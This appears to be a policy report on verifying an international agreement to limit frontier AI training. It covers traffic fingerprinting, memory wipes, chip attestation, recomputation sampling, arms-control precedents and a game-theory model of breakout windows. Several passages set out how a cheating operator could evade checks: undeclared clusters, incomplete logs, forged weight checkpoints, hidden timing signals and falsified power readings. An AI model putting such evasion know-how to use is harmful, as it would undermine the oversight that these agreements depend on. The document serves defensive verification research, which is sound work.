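Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would leave a gap, because later rounds of training use the model's own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. A declared data centre could produce millions of them, truthfully report that it only ran inference, and send the results to a small undeclared cluster that updated the weights. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know what data leaves the data centre.

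### Recording traffic and erasing memory

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Splitters in the optical fibres divert part of the light, which gives inspectors a copy of the traffic. The device calculates a hash of each piece of traffic and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Later, the operator has to produce declared work that matches the stored hashes.

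If an operator doctored the records, their hash would not match. But a matching hash proves only that the records are the ones that crossed the cable, and inspectors would still have to check whether they describe permitted work. The device is also meant to remove secret signals, such as a message hidden in the timing of the traffic. It would not cover data moved over a cable that inspectors had missed or on a disk that someone carried out. The device is still a design, though *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

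Governments could also limit the traffic between groups of chips inside the building, as MIRI suggests, because large training runs normally exchange huge amounts of data. If a model has a trillion weights and an update uses one byte for each, sending one update over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take almost 28 hours, while sending the text of an answer would take a fraction of a second. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would slow training but not rule it out.

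A recorder on the outside cables would also miss a model that the operator trained and kept inside. To remove any such model, inspectors could make the operator periodically erase the machines' memory and reload only approved models. *Memory Wipes*, an article by samdorey published by Amodo, explains how the operator could prove the erasure. Inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the memory, then ask for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine can return them all only if it has overwritten everything it held before.

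The proof fails if the machine has memory that inspectors don't know about, or if it can pass the numbers to another machine for storage. Some memory may also be impossible to wipe. The aim is to finish in minutes, but an early test on one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hold 100 copies of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight.

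### This model is the one that was tested

If a developer could test a weak model and then run a stronger one, the test would be worthless. One way to prevent this is to have the chip report which model it is running. When the chip starts, secure boot lets it load only approved system software. That software calculates a hash of the model's weights and signs a report with a secret key built into the chip. Inspectors then compare the hash with the tested model's hash.

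Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features that let two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Flaws in the silicon can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips would have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

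A separate security processor beside the chip would be easier to protect. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one that would inspect everything passing to and from the chip and block forbidden work, under rules that the parties could change only together. Ansari points out that this creates a single point of failure, and that no published work establishes how much it would slow the chip.

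Inspectors can avoid trusting the operator's chips by repeating some of the work on machines they trust. The operator logs every input and output, along with the model and settings used, and gives inspectors a hash of the log so that they can detect any later changes. Inspectors then pick entries at random. For each entry, a trusted machine runs the tested model on the logged input and compares its output with the logged one. The outputs should differ if the operator used another model.

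Results can also differ without any cheating. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. To three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheat has room to hide messages or slightly altered software.

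*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of these differences are predictable. Two Nvidia chips of the same type gave identical results when they ran the same software with the same settings. The operator would also have to record how many requests the chip was processing together, which adds one number to the log at each step. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, and it exactly reproduced a full pass through a small language model. Some compressed models were exceptions because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

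When results must match exactly, rounding errors are evidence of what the chip was doing. If an operator secretly processed an extra request alongside the declared ones, the declared results would often change slightly. But Cankaya found that when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), the number of requests stopped affecting the result, so exact matching might not detect a hidden request.

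Recomputation can establish which model ran, but not whether the test it passed was adequate. MIRI says AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. The same model can also do more with better tools or more time to work, so the log would also have to include the tools and time it had.

### How much work to repeat

Suppose inspectors recompute a random 1 per cent of the logged segments, and 300 segments are false. Each false segment has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 300 are left out is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 69 false segments, that chance would be about 50 per cent.

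The total number of segments has little effect on this result, but it determines what share of the log 300 segments of cheating would be. They would be 3 per cent of a log with 10,000 segments and 0.03 per cent of a log with a million. Checking a 1 per cent sample would also take relatively little computing power. For a data centre with the capacity of 81,000 H100s, like the one at Horinger, it would occupy the equivalent of about 810 H100s if the trusted machines were equally efficient.

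Above all, the calculation assumes that the log is complete. If the operator never logged the forbidden work, inspectors could recompute every logged segment and find nothing wrong. They would therefore also need traffic records and power measurements, which could show that the chips did more work than was logged.

The operator must also commit to the log before learning which segments inspectors will choose. False segments must reliably fail the check, and honest ones must almost always pass. In a log of a million segments, 300 of them false, inspectors would recompute 10,000 and expect to draw three false ones. If only half of the false segments failed the check, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. If one honest segment in a thousand failed, inspectors would also have about ten false alarms to investigate.

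### This training run follows the declared code and data

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the data and code used in between. Inspectors pick an interval, load the weights saved at its start, repeat the training, and see whether they get the weights saved at its end. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who pay a company to adapt a model. This version splits the training into blocks that several machines can check at the same time. Hashes show whether anyone has changed the records, and the recomputed numbers have to match within a set tolerance.

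Sampling gives weaker protection here than for inference. A 90-day run saved every hour has only 2,160 segments. If the operator used forbidden data for ten of those hours, a 1 per cent sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, inspectors would have to repeat about a quarter of the run.

Shorter segments would help, because ten hours contain 600 one-minute segments, and a 1 per cent sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if each saved copy took up 10 terabytes, saving one every minute would require 1.3 million terabytes, compared with about 22,000 for hourly copies. The operator could instead keep a hash for every minute and recreate the missing copies on request, but only if the training software gave exactly the same result each time. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, though according to the paper,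 the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using such software with little loss of speed.

An operator might also skip the training and invent a series of saved weights that passes the test. Baker and colleagues say that detecting such forgeries needs further tests, and they list code and data designed to fool the checks among the unsolved problems. Even an accurate record could describe a prohibited run, so inspectors would still have to examine the code and data.

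### A data centre that both sides trust

Repeating the work requires the operator's weights and data, which are among a country's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre with two layers of security. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, so it could trust the results. The host country would control the surrounding room, block cables and radio signals, and search people as they left. Only a short, agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out.

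If inspectors ran 10,000 tests, the pass or fail answers would contain at most 1,250 bytes, while a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte. Limiting inspectors to these answers therefore protects the weights very well, but it protects ideas less well because a few sentences can describe a valuable new training method. Governments will argue about how much risk of leaking such ideas to accept.

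In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya combines this kind of isolated data centre with traffic recording and random sampling. The equipment could be added to existing sites, and no chip would have to be trusted by both sides. Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the shared data centre unnecessary. They let an operator prove that a model produced an output without revealing the model's weights, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say they take a great deal of computation for AI. If a proof took a million times as much computation as producing the output, an operator who set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute could prove one output in a billion, so it could falsify almost 700 million outputs before the chance of being caught reached 50 per cent.

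### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and physical sensors combined with recomputation. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to check both what declared chips do and whether undeclared chips exist, so in principle any one could verify an agreement by itself. The scheme is designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months.

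Several layers of verification are useful because each is likely to have flaws. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 94 per cent of the time. If there were also a one in five chance that the cheat had found a trick that defeats all three, that figure would fall to 75 per cent. Layers that rely on the same log or the same chip supplier could easily share such a weakness. Human sources add more protection than another device of the same kind, because an engineer's willingness to report a violation doesn't depend on whether a chip's key is secure.

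Extra layers of verification also help little if they all cover only declared chips, because a government that was almost certain to be caught training on those chips would use undeclared ones instead.

The technical layers are stronger when inspectors compare the results from each. Power meters can show roughly how much computing a site did, and the checked log shows how much of it the declared work accounts for. The operator would have to explain any large difference. The comparison can't be exact, because chips spend varying amounts of time waiting for data. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were 10 per cent too low, the operator could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 of them. That would be enough to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than a day.

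### What had been built by late 2026

On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI. Amodo was already building a pilot, on a rack of H200s, that combines network recorders with a statistical method for checking whether outputs came from the declared model. It was also working on power analysis and memory erasure, and it hosted the chip that Kimpson measured. Amodo does not appear to have published results from the full pilot.

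Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project focused on attacking such systems. Lucid, a start-up, is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its cluster for real work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model is loaded on them. The institute's own red team, which plays the role of a cheating operator, will try to forge the chips' reports, falsify the power readings and smuggle data out. Lucid will not see the red team's test plan in advance and has agreed to let the results be published, including failures.

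Lucid Computing's targets include estimating compute from power to within 10 per cent. The project is due to last 18 months, and no findings from the red team seem to have appeared by the end of November 2026. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists a single cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips.

Lucid reports that the basic methods have advanced much further than the systems around them. Amodo, which grades progress across the field, rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of network recorders and physical audits as not on track. Work on attacking recomputation systems had not started.

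Even if Lucid's tests succeed, they will fall far short of proving that the system can withstand cheating by a state. The institute has agreed to host the equipment, whereas a government that wanted to cheat would control the building, the staff and perhaps the chip designer, and could spend years preparing. Lucid says the system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

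### Chinese chips and chips already installed

Most of the methods could in principle be added to existing data centres, and the pilots use chips that companies already own. The experiments on power and exact recomputation used Nvidia hardware, so there is much less evidence about Huawei hardware.

| Method | Chips already installed | Chinese chips | What a cheat would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports | Only where the built-in security is strong enough | Washington would have to trust Huawei's design | The secret key or the system software |
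| Traffic recording | Devices fit onto existing cables | Should work at the edge of the site, whatever the chip | Unrecorded cables and portable disks |
| Recomputation | Works if the operator logs the right settings | Needs trusted Huawei chips or a program that imitates them | The completeness of the log |
| Memory erasure | Possible but slow | Possible in principle | Memory that inspectors don't know about |
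| Power measurement | Sensors fit around the supply cable | Needs new recordings of permitted work | The recordings |

Recomputation would probably be the hardest of the add-on methods to transfer. China already has Nvidia chips on which to repeat American computations, though it might suspect that Nvidia had tampered with them. The United States would have to obtain Huawei chips and would have the same suspicion about them. Cankaya's approach could get around this by using a program that imitates the chip and runs on ordinary processors chosen by the inspecting side. To write such a program for Huawei's chips, engineers would need to know exactly how those chips round numbers, which they could start measuring before there is an agreement.

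## Inspection, espionage and the dispute over how much checking is enough

A government might refuse to let foreigners install sensors and recorders even if all of them worked. Equipment that shows whether a data centre is being used within the rules can also show how the laboratory inside it works, how much compute the country could use in a crisis, and which sites serve the military. Each government has to decide how much of this to expose and how much doubt about the other side's compliance it can tolerate.

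### Why arms control is rare

Armed forces cost the world about 2.2 per cent of its output in 2016. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors would also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

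Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state proposes terms for settling their disputes. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and, if it accepts the terms, whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The watching state can respond with sanctions, its own arms build-up or war. For a deal to last, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the arming state is deterred, without learning so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and use what it knows.

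A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 in each round and has a one in ten chance of succeeding, which would be worth 50. Before counting the risk of losing the deal, cheating gains 4 on average. The deal is worth 10 and is lost if the cheating is exposed, so cheating stops paying once the chance of exposure reaches 40 per cent. Success exposes the programme, which accounts for 10 of those 40 percentage points. Inspectors therefore need to catch at least a third of the programmes that have not yet succeeded.

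Suppose spies and satellites alone would catch 10 per cent of violations. Inspections can raise that figure, but each extra percentage point also gives the watching state knowledge worth 0.2 in a conflict, and that state would break the deal for a gain of more than 6. Inspections could therefore add up to 30 points, for a total of 40 per cent, without giving it a reason to break the deal, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable inspections. If each point gave away twice as much, the maximum total would be 25 per cent, too low for any inspection system to satisfy both sides.

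The model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Governments could respond to a stronger temptation by inspecting more, and they would never need perfect detection. The obstacle is that the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore whatever else it learns.

Iraq provides the clearest evidence that fear of espionage can lead a state to obstruct inspectors, because it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and still obstructed them. Almost all the obstruction involved places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. The same service had hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings,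 his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and their successors could misread a Chinese refusal to allow an inspection in the same way.

The British navy had a similar worry in the early 1930s. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister in charge feared that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards.

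The INF Treaty shows how governments can ease the problem. American negotiators asked for fewer inspections and proposed a sensor for the one Soviet factory they would monitor. The sensor could detect a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. The agreement depended partly on this technology and partly on Soviet political leaders reconsidering which secrets were worth keeping, after they concluded that the armed forces had been hiding waste and incompetence more than real military secrets.

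According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in those races, whether or not fear of inspections caused it. Their evidence is enough to show that this fear can prevent an agreement, but other causes were often present too.

### Whether AI is in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 kinds of weapons technology to study why some are easier to control than others. They used two variables. The first is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely they must inspect it. The second is how many uses it has in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else an inspection would reveal.

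| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: a "dead zone" where agreements fail |

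Nuclear inspections are tolerable because a visitor to a power station learns little about the country's army. Satellites were much harder to inspect. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. Inspections might have settled the matter, but satellites also guided missiles, gathered intelligence and carried commercial traffic, so inspectors could have learned military and commercial secrets.

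Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. Inspectors would need access to a military AI system's inner workings to recognise it, and the same methods would be in use throughout the armed forces and the economy. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that anyone could then respond only after the damage was done.

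Coe and Vaynman's argument is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a cap on all large training runs, because inspectors enforcing a cap would not have to determine what a model was for. They mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been much easier to check than limits on military vehicles, but it would have harmed the civilian economy. A cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check than a ban on military AI, but it would also harm the civilian economy.

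Under a cap, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation. That is fairly easy at a site with 100,000 chips, so a frontier data centre is more like a warship than a cyber weapon. A cluster of a few dozen chips, or a new training method, falls in the dead zone. Daley similarly places large AI sites between missile silos and biotechnology.

Governments can also change how easy it is to tell military technology from civilian technology. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles had moved into silos, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the silos. Both probably helped, but the silos are the more practical precedent, because governments could similarly keep military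 work out of the data centres that inspectors will visit. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. But a separate military data centre would still have to obey the cap, so somebody would have to check it, or the governments would have to agree to keep it small.

### What inspectors could learn

Daley describes much of what a government could infer from records collected to check compliance. The table groups his examples by type of record and adds the risk that a list of sites could help an enemy attack those sites.

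| Record | What it is meant to show | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and locations | Whether chips are missing | Reserves of compute, and targets for attack or sabotage |
| Use and outages | The size of training runs | How fast the state could mobilise its compute, and how reliable it is |
| Network traffic and connections | Whether the chips are training together | How the laboratory organises its work |
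| Regular summaries of activity | Whether declarations are accurate | The pace of experiments and the timing of the next model |
| Requests to restrict access | Which areas need special rules | Which sites do military or intelligence work |

Even if each record is harmless by itself, an intelligence agency could combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. The agency could also keep the data for years and analyse them again with better AI, so the host would have to consider what a future system might find in them.

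### Which side has more to lose

Closed states usually risk more from inspections because less about them is already public. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, and it pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted. China has similar reasons to resist. It controls its press and has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and Chinese officials have long argued that such secrecy protects the weaker side. If China gave an honest count of its chips, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working, how many chips Huawei could make and how many smuggled ones China relied on. If the total were low, Washington might decide to race.

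The United States has less to fear from a count, because many of its large data centres are already public knowledge. Its most valuable secrets are the weights and training methods of its leading models, which are easy to carry away. Washington has already complained about distillation, so it would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the laboratories.

Bargaining is harder because the two sides need to verify different things. Washington most needs a complete count of Chinese chips, which Beijing has strong reasons to withhold. Beijing can already find many of the American data centres but needs to know what they are being used for, which is what American companies most want to hide. Identical inspection rules would therefore expose each side in a different way, and each would be tempted to weaken the rules that the other needed most.

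### Showing inspectors less

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection through "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many buildings inspectors enter, though the inspectors choose which ones. This suits a chemical plant, where a forbidden product would be in the tanks, but in a data centre the evidence would be in the computers that the host wanted to log off.

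Inspectors could also stay at the edge of a site, much as the Korean Armistice limited inspectors to named ports of entry. They could count chips at the gates without going inside, but they would not learn what the chips did.

A neutral organisation could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Scher and colleagues quote a nuclear safeguards clause that requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". But the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Rivals have also rarely relied on outsiders to verify bilateral agreements. *Who Watches?*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish disarmament research group, found that in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in such agreements, the two states checked each other. The centre suggests starting with governments that oversee laboratories and building an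 international inspectorate over time.

Computers can do some of the filtering by releasing only short, agreed answers, as an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggests for a US-China treaty. But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors keep changing the question. If they could ask whether a training run was above any threshold they chose, they could halve the range of possible sizes with each answer, and after ten answers it would be 1/1,024 of the original range. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

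Shared control of the instruments can reduce exposure further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a design in which the operator sends underlying data to a protected facility only when an inspector challenges a particular record. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a security processor that would enforce the rules locally, so no report of the chip's activity would have to leave the building.

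Such systems will produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a cheat could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, but that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation. It proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, until they can tell a technical error from cheating. An honest operator would then reveal very little unless something went wrong.

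Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal least of all. You could use one to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. A guesser would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

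The equivalent for AI uses mathematical proofs instead of balls. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of a training run used the agreed data and weights, then combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Adapting a small part of an existing model is the natural place to start, because most of the weights stay fixed. The proofs require extra computation, and they have the same gap as a checked log, because a developer could carry out a second run in secret without producing a certificate.

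Daley proposes a further requirement, filterability, which means that the host should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that recent research on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state, a claim Daley calls conjecture. Harack and colleagues are more confident that modern cryptography can protect both sides' secrets. If they are right, Vaynman and Volpe are too pessimistic about data centres, because inspectors could check compliance with a rule without reading the code.

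### How much checking is enough

The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year was only partly about seismology. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification found that technical evidence does not determine how much checking is adequate. Instruments have measurable error rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they can exploit the uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear explosion in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and hiding the work.

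Even ranking past treaties by strictness requires judgement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 agreements on six factors, including how far inspectors could go and how independent they were. Users can set the weight of each factor, which changes the ranking.

Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's overstate the importance of domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because inspections that would satisfy them would also give away too much. The INF talks partly support this view, since safer inspections made a deal possible. But in 1963 the US Joint Chiefs wanted to continue nuclear testing for its own sake, so no inspection system would have removed their objection to a ban. Gallagher's explanation is probably better when influential officials don't want the agreement at all.

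An AI cap would require the two governments to agree on the smallest secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how reliably and how soon they must find it. The governments would also need rules for combining runs at several sites and for revising the limit as methods improve. Opponents could use any of these questions as a reason to reject the agreement.

### Daley's feedback loop

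Daley argues that fear of spying and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes the other side doubt its compliance more. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle, because the same software that finds a forbidden training run can extract other secrets from the records.

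The test-ban talks fit this pattern fairly well, since Soviet fear of spies and American fear of hidden tests seem to have reinforced each other. The opposite happened in the INF talks, because both leaders wanted the treaty and negotiators found that less access would be enough. So the cycle is a danger, but governments can stop it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. When they are not, a demand for more proof may simply be a way of refusing a deal.

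A shock could weaken the cycle or strengthen it. In the invented example above, inspectors had to catch at least a third of secret programmes, and neither side could safely allow inspections that caught more than 40 per cent. If a frightening AI incident convinced both governments that an unrestrained race would be worse than they thought, raising the value of the deal from 10 to 20, inspectors would need to catch only 11 per cent. If the incident instead convinced them that a secret advance would be more decisive, worth 80 rather than 50, inspectors would need to catch 67 per cent, which is more than either side could safely allow. If both changes happened together, inspectors would need to catch 28 per cent, and a deal would still be possible.

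The history is similarly mixed. After the Cuban missile crisis, fear of a shared danger seems to have made the United States and the Soviet Union more flexible about inspections, though not enough to agree on a complete test ban. In the case of Iraq, by contrast, American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the country was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They mostly presumed this, because they expected a skilled deceiver to leave little evidence. The United States tolerated this uncertainty until the attacks of September 2001, but went to war over it afterwards.

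Countries sometimes accept openness even when they see little danger. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many American supporters of binding treaties turned to voluntary openness and joint projects on nuclear security in the 1990s, when the risk of war with Russia seemed low. They could accept looser checks because Russia no longer looked like an enemy. After an AI shock, the United States and China would probably still see each other as enemies.

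Greater danger may also lead governments to want stricter limits, which need closer checking. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter much less. Similarly, a small secret AI project would be more valuable under a full pause on frontier AI than under a generous cap. Two governments could therefore fail to reach an agreement even if fear made them willing to accept more inspectors and more doubt about compliance, if the same fear also made them demand a pause.

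Daley recommends holding joint tests before negotiating positions harden, with the methods of cheating agreed in advance and independent teams replicating the results. Washington and Beijing could also each decide privately now how large a violation inspectors would have to catch. Neither would need to trust the other to make that decision, and it would be harder for opponents of a later agreement to raise the standard each time inspectors came close to meeting it.

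## How much time a secret advance leaves for a response

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can still respond. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government took six years to admit the violation, but the delay did little harm because the radar was unfinished and could not have protected the country by itself. By contrast, a secret advance in AI might decide the race between the US and China in less than a year.

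Arms controllers call a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit a breakout. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer restore the other side's position. Detection must leave enough of that time to respond. A 1989 US government paper on verifying cuts in long-range nuclear weapons separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and taking countermeasures in time.

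Research on AI verification has focused on collecting information. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and don't specify what response would deter a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also leaves enforcement aside, though it suggests that verification and enforcement together should make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

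### How long a follower needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long the response window would be during a pause and whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to use it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already learned. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

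To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gap is six units and the follower at first covers one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and the follower's speed has fallen to 0.6. Catching up takes about 12 months, compared with six at a constant speed.

Gan's follower also needs 12 months, because Gan set the model to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Scher and colleagues put the time at around six months if the United States paused alone. In Gan's main example, shortening the time to six months would rule out the agreement from the start.

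During the pause, neither country trains stronger models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. In the invented example, two years of growth would raise the follower's own research from 0.2 to 0.8 units a month and let it catch up in about five months. Gan's fuller calculation gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. A government that compared declared models would see the same lead as on the first day, although it had lost more than half its time to respond.

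Compute may not grow that fast. If it doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI reports for the chips sold each quarter, research capacity would grow at two-thirds of the rate Gan assumes, and the window would shrink more slowly.

### What a cheat stands to gain

Gan's example assigns each country invented values of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race.

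| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a side that cheats and is caught in time gets a race worth 1.0 instead of a victory worth 3.2. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because its expected value (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly the 2.5 that honest restraint would bring.

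Inspectors who would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme still have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within a 12-month window, because some searches succeed early. That chance is the minimum needed to deter cheating, so inspectors have to work faster to maintain it as the window shrinks.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than its gain from the agreement, which is 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys inspectors who would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme and have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within 6.9 months. Gan calls this 6.9-month period the critical window. If the response window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and the two governments would rather race.

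### When the example agreement fails

The table tracks a proposed 36-month pause. The agreement is supportable, meaning both governments could rationally accept and keep it, as long as they get more from it than the 1.0 they would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average detection that still deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Supportable? |
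|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer supportable. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would pay for them.

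A fixed deadline for detection would therefore become useless as the pause went on. Suppose the agreement required inspectors to find any breakout within a year, and the follower began one at month 12. Inspectors who found it ten months later would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found it. The IAEA took almost eleven months after North Korea's declaration to find the country non-compliant, which would already be too slow six months into this pause.

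The end date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the speed of the response. Gan reports the following results from changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never starts |
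| Restarting development takes one month | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
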